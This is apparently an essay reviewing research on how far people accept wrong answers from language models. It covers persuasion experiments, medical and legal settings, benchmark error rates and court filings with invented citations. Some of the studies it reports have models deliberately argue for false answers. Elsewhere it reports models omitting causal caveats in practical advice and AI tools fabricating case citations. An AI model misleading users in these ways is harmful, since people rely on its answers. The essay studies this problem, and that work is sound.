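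One of the ordinary questions came close to testing an obvious error. A sourdough starter that doubles in size every day reaches half its day-10 size on day 9. The researchers sometimes assigned GPT-4.5 to argue for day 5, and in 54 percent of those conversations it eventually admitted that this was wrong. Across all the questions, participants who initially disagreed with a model adopted its answer 71 percent of the time if it kept its position and 8 percent of the time if it gave way. The model had trouble defending an answer that a simple calculation disproves, so conversation can protect people from some obvious errors. That protection may depend on the model, since GPT-5 gave way in none of the 702 conversations in the fourth experiment, which left out the sourdough question.

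### Arguments, hints and human advisers

Some students in the third experiment had no conversation and saw only a single line from "The LLM Assistant" stating which answer was correct, which is much closer to a cockpit message. Without feedback, 16 to 19 percent of these students gave up their most confident correct answer after a wrong hint, compared with 38 to 48 percent after a conversation. So more than half of the effect of a conversation seems to have come from the argument rather than from being told the machine's answer.

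Conversation also helped people recognise false answers. During the first four conversations, students who received no feedback and disagreed with the adviser switched to its answer 81 percent of the time when it was right and 48 percent when it was wrong. When students received only hints, the figures were 25 and 32 percent, so they were no better at resisting wrong hints than right ones.

Yet in the fifth conversation, students who had resisted false arguments were about as easy to persuade as students whose adviser had always been right. Jones and colleagues suggest that those who had resisted were confident enough to keep their answers but not to conclude that the adviser was unreliable. The workers in Beck's experiment, who saw three wrong statements in a row and carried on as before, may have reacted the same way.

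In the fourth experiment, the adviser was either GPT-5 or another participant, and everybody received feedback. People ended up agreeing with the model in 83 percent of conversations and with the human adviser in 65 percent, including conversations in which the adviser supported their original answer. In first conversations where the participant and adviser disagreed, the gap was wider, at 83 percent for the model and 50 percent for the human.

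People were probably responding to a better-informed and more articulate adviser, so this result does not show that they prefer machines. Nobody told the participants whether their adviser was a human or an AI. Of those with a human adviser, 53 percent thought it was an AI, and they followed its advice about as often as those who thought it was a person. The human advisers were ordinary participants who had to defend a randomly assigned answer, often on a subject they knew little about. One claimed that Mount Everest "isn't even a mile tall". The model wrote messages about four times as long and used mathematics in 59 percent of its conversations, compared with 13 percent for the humans.

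Participants who rated themselves as more expert in physics, logic or probability answered more questions correctly at the start, but they were no harder to persuade. In the first three experiments, participants who enjoy effortful thinking were somewhat harder to persuade.

### "Cognitive surrender"

In *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, Shaw and Nave (2026) also found that people who dislike effortful thinking were more easily misled. They gave 1,372 people questions adapted from the Cognitive Reflection Test, which is known for problems with a tempting wrong answer. In the best-known problem from the original test, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Many people say the ball costs 10 cents. The right answer is 5 cents, because with a 10-cent ball the bat would cost $1.10 and the total would be $1.20.

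Some participants answered questions alone, and others could consult an AI chatbot if they wanted to. Hidden instructions made the chatbot give right answers to some questions and wrong answers to others. In the first of three experiments, participants with access to the chatbot scored 25 percentage points higher than those working alone when the chatbot was right, and 15 points lower when it was wrong.

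These problems test the popular claim better than most of the ones Jones and colleagues used, because people can often check an answer with simple arithmetic. Someone who accepts a chatbot's answer of 10 cents needs only one addition to discover the mistake. People may still get such problems wrong, because they don't feel a need to check the wrong answer.

Shaw and Nave call the pattern "cognitive surrender", meaning that people adopt the AI's answer with minimal scrutiny. They treat the rise and fall in accuracy as its signature. But accuracy would also rise and fall with the chatbot's if people read its explanation carefully and found it convincing. Alberdi and colleagues' objection to "over-reliance" applies to "surrender" too, because the word describes a state of mind, which the scores don't measure. Using the chatbot also made people more confident, even when it was wrong, but this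 is compatible with either interpretation.

In another of the experiments, participants earned money for correct answers and learned after each question whether they had been right, but the faulty chatbot still lowered their accuracy. Feedback had a larger effect in the study by Jones and colleagues, probably because the advisers' records were so clear. A student whose adviser had failed four times out of four could expect another failure. Shaw and Nave's participants used a chatbot that was sometimes right and sometimes wrong, so they could learn from feedback to be careful but not which answer to distrust.

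### Medical questions

Language models that are not deliberately made to fail can help people far more often than they mislead them. In *Characterizing Rhetorical Misalignment in Decision-Making with Language Models* (Cheng, Chan and colleagues, 2026), 162 people who reported medical training or clinical experience answered questions from the American medical licensing examination, read an analysis by one of eight language models, and could then change their answers. Their accuracy rose from 45.7 to 57.5 percent.

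On average across the models, people changed a right answer to a wrong one in 2.81 percent of cases. That percentage is of all cases, including those where the person's first answer was already wrong. Among people who started with the right answer and read an analysis from a model that had got the question wrong, 10.3 percent switched to a wrong answer. Most of the others kept the right one, even though the questions were difficult and the group as a whole scored below half.

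Some of those switches had little to do with the model's error. When the model and the participant were both right, 5.6 percent still changed to a wrong answer. Reading a long analysis can evidently make people doubt a correct answer even when the analysis supports it.

One question concerned a patient with earwax who could hear well. The participant first used the patient's good hearing to reason, correctly, that the wax was causing no trouble. A few minutes later, the model's analysis acknowledged that the patient reported good hearing but added that the wax "may be contributing to undiagnosed hearing loss", and the participant switched answers. The analysis gave the participant a reason to worry about a problem that the reported good hearing did not rule out.

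Refusing good advice was the more common mistake. Only 36.4 percent of people who started with a wrong answer and read an analysis from a model that was right changed to the right answer. The models were right in 65 percent of cases, so participants would have scored higher by copying them every time. Cheng and colleagues classify most of the participants' explanations for changing their answers as "authority bias", because people said they regarded the AI as a reliable source. That is often a good reason to change an answer when a person gets fewer than half of the questions right.

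Citations can make people much less likely to reject a wrong answer. *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026) describes an experiment in which 46 physicians answered 736 questions between them, first alone and then with a language model. Their accuracy rose from 70.8 to 82.6 percent. The physicians also judged whether the model's cited sources supported its answer. They resisted 92 percent of the model's incorrect recommendations when they saw no supporting source, but only 35 percent when they thought that at least one source supported the answer. Supporting sources also raised the rate at which they adopted correct recommendations, from 34 to 77 percent.

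The study did not randomly assign physicians good or bad sources, and those who already found an answer plausible may have judged its sources more generously. Some wrong answers may also have been more plausible than others, and so easier to find support for. But the 92 percent figure shows that physicians who switched to the machine's answer usually believed they had checked it and found evidence for it, and seldom switched merely because it differed from their own.

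### Looking it up

An independent search should be a better check than a source chosen by the model. In *Confirmation Bias* (2026), Recchia, Mangat and colleagues gave 106 British freelancers 48 two-choice questions about contract law, the law of evidence, surgery and translation into Lojban, an invented language. For each question, participants rated how likely each answer was to be correct, read GPT-4's answer, and then spent about 20 minutes researching the question online without AI. They knew that GPT-4 was usually but not always right. It was right on 36 of the 48 questions.

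After their research, participants were on average more confident in GPT-4's answer than before, even when it was wrong. Their confidence rose less for wrong answers than for right ones, so the research was of some use.

The participants' written comments suggest that many searched for something that would refute GPT-4, found nothing, and took this as confirmation. One wrote of having "no choice but to lean towards the answer AI provided". In principle, an unsuccessful search is a reason to become more confident. Suppose a model is right 75 percent of the time, and 20 minutes of research turns up a contradiction for 30 percent of its wrong answers and 5 percent of its right ones. Someone who finds no contradiction should raise the probability that the model is right from 75 to about 80 percent. The mistake is to overestimate how much a layperson can find out about the law of evidence in 20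 minutes.

Recchia and colleagues tried to improve the searches by giving half of the participants a list of questions to investigate, also written by GPT-4, but the lists did not help. For the answers that GPT-4 had got wrong, experts thought only 39 percent of the suggested questions were likely to lead a non-expert towards the truth. Some participants followed the list, found that the results agreed with GPT-4, and stopped there.

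Participants' final answers were about 74 percent correct, whether or not they had the list. If they had copied GPT-4's answer every time, they would have scored 75 percent and each saved about 16 hours of research.

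## Do the older findings apply to language models?

In the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, Bengio, Clare and colleagues argue that automation bias persists with new AI tools. They cite studies of medical diagnosis and two experiments described earlier. The co-writing experiment had no wrong answers for people to follow. In Beck and colleagues' experiment, the workers could compare the AI's suggestion with the table in front of them. This makes it a good test of whether people treat an AI's suggestion like a cockpit message, but it doesn't resemble asking a chatbot about a tax rule with nothing to check the answer against.

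A better argument that the older findings apply to language models is that the explanations for the errors don't depend on the type of machine. If people check less because a machine is usually right and checking takes effort, a language model should have the same effect as a fault detector. The older findings also came from very different devices, including cockpit displays, prescribing software and a grammar checker, so it would be surprising if language models were an exception.

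The argument for caution is that people using a language model may have less chance to notice an error. The airline pilots who got a false fire message had other indicators to consult. Someone who reads a plausible paragraph about tax law may have no contradicting information, and believing it would then not be a commission error in Skitka's sense. Bengio and colleagues note that the size of the bias seems to vary with the task, the interface and accountability. The older percentages therefore can't be applied directly to chatbots, which differ from cockpits in some ways that should raise them and others that should lower them.

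### With and without a second source

Skitka's students only had to look down to see a gauge that was always accurate, but chatbot users rarely have anything like it. *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (Biswas and Lin, 2026) examined 489,283 exchanges in which a user replied to a chatbot. Among the answers that made a checkable claim or recommendation, 31.9 percent invoked research, experts or another outside authority, but only 1.33 percent included a written web address. The saved conversations may leave out some links that users saw on the screen, so 1.33 percent is probably too low, but the gap between the two figures is very wide.

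Users questioned or disputed 28.7 percent of these answers. A user who asks "Are you sure?" is consulting the same system again, though, and the records don't show which users opened another website without mentioning it or which objections were correct.

People should follow more wrong answers when they have no second source, because checking one is the easiest way to catch errors. Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026) come close to testing this in *To Believe or Not To Believe*. They asked 162 people to judge 15 answers that an AI had supposedly extracted from three articles about threatened animals. On average, 30 percent of the answers were wrong. One group could open the full article, another saw the three most relevant paragraphs, and a third saw only an explanation from a language model told to justify the answer. The last two columns below are calculated from the published averages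 for acceptance and accuracy.

| What people could consult | Answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Correct answers accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full article | 71.5% | about 26% | about 91% |
| Three paragraphs | 64.7% | about 19% | about 84% |
| AI explanation | 86.5% | about 60% | about 98% |

People who had the AI's explanation instead of the article accepted more than twice as many wrong answers. The researchers had told them that a different AI would check each answer, so they may have thought they had an independent second source. The difference came mainly from answers that summarised several points, such as an article's main finding. All three groups were similarly accurate on simple facts, such as where a study took place.

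Even with the article available, people accepted about a quarter of the wrong answers. Irons and colleagues excluded responses from people who appeared not to have used the article, so the remaining errors must come from people who opened it but missed the relevant passage, misread it or overruled it. In ordinary use, some people won't open the source at all, so providing one would probably help less.

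### Known error rates and feedback

Skitka's written scenarios gave the reliability of each source as a percentage. Chatbot users may see a general warning that the system makes mistakes, but not how often it makes them on the kind of question they are asking. Without that figure, users who have seen a few absurd answers may reject good ones, and users who have seen only good answers may trust the model on subjects where it is poor.

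A direct test would tell some users a model's error rate and withhold it from others, but there seem to be no such experiments. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026) lists several experiments that instead varied how individual wrong answers were presented, for example by adding a disclaimer or words of uncertainty. Irons and colleagues cite evidence that hedging in the first person, as in "I'm not sure, but", lowers trust and makes users more accurate. This helps only if the model hedges when it is wrong. Knowing the error rate might also help less than hoped, since Skitka's students underestimated their aid's reliability and still followed most of its wrong directives.

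How much feedback people get in ordinary use depends on the task. A programmer finds out within seconds if a line of code doesn't run, but somebody who puts a wrong date in a speech may never hear about it. Without feedback, people have no reason to become more careful, so they should keep relying on the model as much as they did at first. In the experiments described earlier, feedback helped much more against an adviser that had always been wrong than against a chatbot that was only sometimes wrong, which is the more realistic case.

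### Other tasks and time pressure

Skitka's students also had a joystick to attend to, and people in the complacency experiments of 1993 detected failures well when they had no other task. Someone who types a question into a chatbot and waits usually gives the answer their full attention, which should make them rely on it less. This is the best reason to expect chatbot users to do better than Skitka's students.

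Shaw and Nave tested a related condition, time pressure. A faulty chatbot lowered accuracy with or without it, and an accurate chatbot offset some of the harm from hurrying. Their participants had no second task, so it is still an open question whether having one makes people follow more wrong answers from language models. The question matters more now that people leave AI agents to carry out long tasks while they do something else, which puts them in much the same position as a pilot monitoring an autopilot.

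### Fluent explanations

*When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (Okumura, 2026) describes two ways in which advice from language models differs from older automated advice. First, it comes with a fluent explanation, which makes it more credible. A cockpit message, by contrast, gives no reasons. Second, language models sound the same on every subject, so users who can't check the advice in a particular field get little warning from its tone.

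Both should increase reliance on wrong answers, but according to research cited in *Trusting the Tool*, explanations reduce over-reliance when checking the answer is easy compared with doing the task alone. If a model solves an equation for x, a student can check the answer by substituting it into the equation. If it explains why a court would probably reject an argument, the explanation may be as hard to check as the conclusion. The experiment by Jones and colleagues isolated the effect better than the one by Irons and colleagues, whose explanation group had also lost access to the article. Wrong arguments in a conversation misled far more students than a one-line hint did.

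Okumura's experiment suggests that language models tend to leave out caveats when asked for practical advice. He gave four models statistics that showed a correlation but could not establish a cause, such as an association between a company's use of AI and its results. When asked for academic scrutiny, the models declined to draw a causal conclusion and explained why in 92 to 100 percent of trials. When asked for practical advice based on the same numbers, they did so in only 7 to 18 percent. A single sentence asking them to reconsider the causal relationship raised the rate to between 71 and 100 percent. The models could evidently give the warning, but a manager who doesn't already suspect a problem would have no reason to ask for it.

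### Advice on request and advice that simply appears

Cockpit messages and spell-checker flags appear without being requested, while chatbot users usually ask first. This could increase reliance, since people tend to ask when they don't know the answer and so have none of their own to compare with the machine's. But search engines and writing programs increasingly show AI answers without a request.

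*AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) tested both arrangements. In five experiments, 3,132 people were asked six questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of a team's uniform, and could decline to answer any of them. The researchers chose questions that their language model nearly always got wrong. In one experiment, some participants could request its advice, and in another the advice appeared automatically. Half of the participants in each gained 10 cents for a correct answer and lost 10 cents for a wrong one.

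| Advice | Money at stake | Declined to answer, without AI | Declined to answer, with AI | Correct, with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| On request | No | 32% | 2% | 11% |
| On request | Yes | 41% | 8% | 16% |
| Automatic | No | 35% | 1% | 7% |
| Automatic | Yes | 39% | 7% | 14% |

In the experiment with advice on request, people without AI got about 28 percent right, so the advice made people less accurate. Whether people had asked for the advice made little difference, although this comparison is between two separate experiments. When they could choose, participants requested advice on an average of 5.3 out of six questions when no money was at stake and 4.5 when it was.

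Marcoccia and colleagues argue that because the advice was usually wrong, the drop in "I don't know" answers can't be sensible delegation to a reliable tool. But participants didn't know that the questions had been chosen to make the model fail. With 10 cents to win or lose, a person who answers gains money on average if the chance of being right is above one half, and many people would reasonably expect an AI to know about films. Newer models the researchers tried were often right on all but the hardest question. The result shows how people treat an answer they can't check, a common situation with chatbots, but none of these errors was obvious to the person who accepted it.

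### How often current models are plainly wrong

The popular claim that people accept obviously wrong choices from machines can apply only to machines that make obvious mistakes, and leading language models now make few of them. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis et al., 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that most people can answer without special knowledge. One question is how many of the coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions form 136 families of four, each with an original and three close variants.

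The five best models answered 96 to 98 percent of the questions correctly on a single try. Kelly and colleagues also calculated how often a model would be right on all 16 attempts if it answered each of the four questions in a family four times. The five averaged 86 percent. One mistake in 16 is enough to fail a family, so this doesn't mean that 14 percent of their answers were wrong. If the mistakes had fallen at random, only about 60 percent of families would have passed. The actual figure is higher because the mistakes cluster on particular questions.

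The choice of model matters a great deal:

| Model | Right on one try | Right on all 16 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 92.4% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 95.6% | 80.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.4% | 73.7% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 68.7% | 18.6% |

These figures probably overstate how often current models make mistakes on simple everyday requests, because Kelly and colleagues kept only questions that at least one earlier model had failed. Visual perception accounted for 73 percent of the wrong answers, so a user who types a question without a picture would see fewer mistakes. The test doesn't cover hard questions, on which a wrong answer is much less likely to be obvious.

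People working alone with pen and paper got 90.8 percent of the original questions right, fewer than the best models did. But people and models tended to fail on different tasks. Counting objects and reading text in pictures were among the easiest tasks for people and the hardest for models, while logical deduction was among the hardest for people and the easiest for models.

Many of the mistakes would also be easy to miss. In 40 percent of the cases that Kelly and colleagues analysed, the answer was off by one or had a single wrong element. Most came without a warning. OpenAI's models expressed doubt or offered an alternative in only 7 percent of their failures, compared with 14 percent for Google's and 39 percent for Anthropic's.

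### What rare errors mean for checking

Suppose a model is right 97 percent of the time and a careful check catches nine in ten of its errors. By the calculation used earlier for Skitka's aid, checking everything is worthwhile only if an error is at least about 37 times as burdensome as a check. An error in the dose of a medicine could easily be that serious, though one in a dinner recipe usually isn't.

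When errors are this rare, personal experience is a poor guide to how often a model is wrong. A model with a 3 percent error rate has roughly a one in five chance of getting 50 questions in a row right, and a model with a 6 percent error rate has about a one in twenty chance. People in the older experiments stopped monitoring during long runs of correct answers. A better model could therefore make fewer errors while its users catch a smaller share of them. Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI*, add that the remaining errors become harder to detect because the output looks more convincing.

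When a person and a language model disagree, the model is sometimes more likely to be right. Suppose the person is right 91 percent of the time and the model 97 percent, and they err independently. When they disagree and one of them is right, it is the model about three times as often as the person. But these are averages, and accuracy varies by task. Someone who counts four mugs when the model counts five should count again and trust the result, whereas the model's answer deserves more weight in a long chain of deductions.

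Asking the model again is easy but works poorly as a check on the best model in the test. GPT-6.2 Astra was wrong on 2.2 percent of single tries, and the chance of its being wrong on all four tries at the same question averaged 2.1 percent, so it repeated nearly all of its mistakes. For Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite the figures were 31 and 16 percent, so repetition would expose many more of its errors. Asking a different company's model doesn't guarantee an independent answer. In one family of questions about space, 15 of the 18 models failed the same variant, although they made few mistakes on the other three. The officers of the *Royal Majesty* had a similar problem with two displays that used the same GPS receiver.

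### Counting incidents

Ibrahim and colleagues tried to find out how often over-reliance leads to harm outside the laboratory. They had three language models read the titles and descriptions of 1,339 entries from the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports about harm involving AI. All three models labelled the same 147 entries (11 percent) as over-reliance. The entries cover all kinds of AI, not only language models.

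The count is uncertain. One of the researchers labelled a sample of 100 entries by hand and agreed with the models on 78. According to the published agreement figures, about 30 percent of the models' positive labels in the sample were wrong, and the models missed 11 cases among the 63 entries they left unlabelled. If the whole database followed the same pattern, it would contain about 310 cases instead of 147. That estimate is also rough, because the sample is described as having 50 entries with the label, while the agreement figures imply 37.

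Like aviation accident reports, the database can't show how often people accept a machine's errors, even if its incidents are counted perfectly. It leaves out the person who noticed a false date and deleted it, and the person who copied one into an essay that nobody checked. The 11 percent is a share of reported incidents, so it would fall if journalists reported more deepfakes, even if users behaved exactly as before.

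### Invented citations in court

Some of the best-documented incidents involve court filings, because judges publish their findings. In *Mata v. Avianca*, a 2023 case that Biswas and Lin cite, an American court sanctioned lawyers who had submitted fake decisions generated by an AI system. Such filings continued despite the publicity.

In 2025, lawyers from two firms filed a brief with false citations in *Lacey v. State Farm*, an insurance dispute in a federal court in California. One lawyer had used AI tools to write an outline and sent it to colleagues at the other firm, who used it in the brief without knowing how he had made it. Michael Wilner, a retired judge whom the court had appointed to deal with part of the case, found that about nine of the 27 citations were wrong in some way and that at least two of the cited decisions did not exist. Nobody at either firm had checked the citations.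 Wilner ordered the firms to pay about $31,000.

A lawyer could have caught these errors in a minute or two by looking up the decisions in a legal database, but they weren't obvious from reading the brief. Wilner wrote that the brief at first persuaded him, and he discovered the problem only when he tried to read the decisions. As far as they knew, the colleagues who used the outline were relying on another lawyer, so their mistake wasn't trusting a machine.

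The lawyers' response when Wilner asked about two of the citations is harder to excuse. They removed those two and filed a corrected brief that still contained other false ones. By then they knew that the research was unreliable, and one invented citation is a strong reason to doubt the others from the same source. They seem to have treated the two errors as isolated, as the second officer of the *Royal Majesty* may have treated the signs that his ship was off course.
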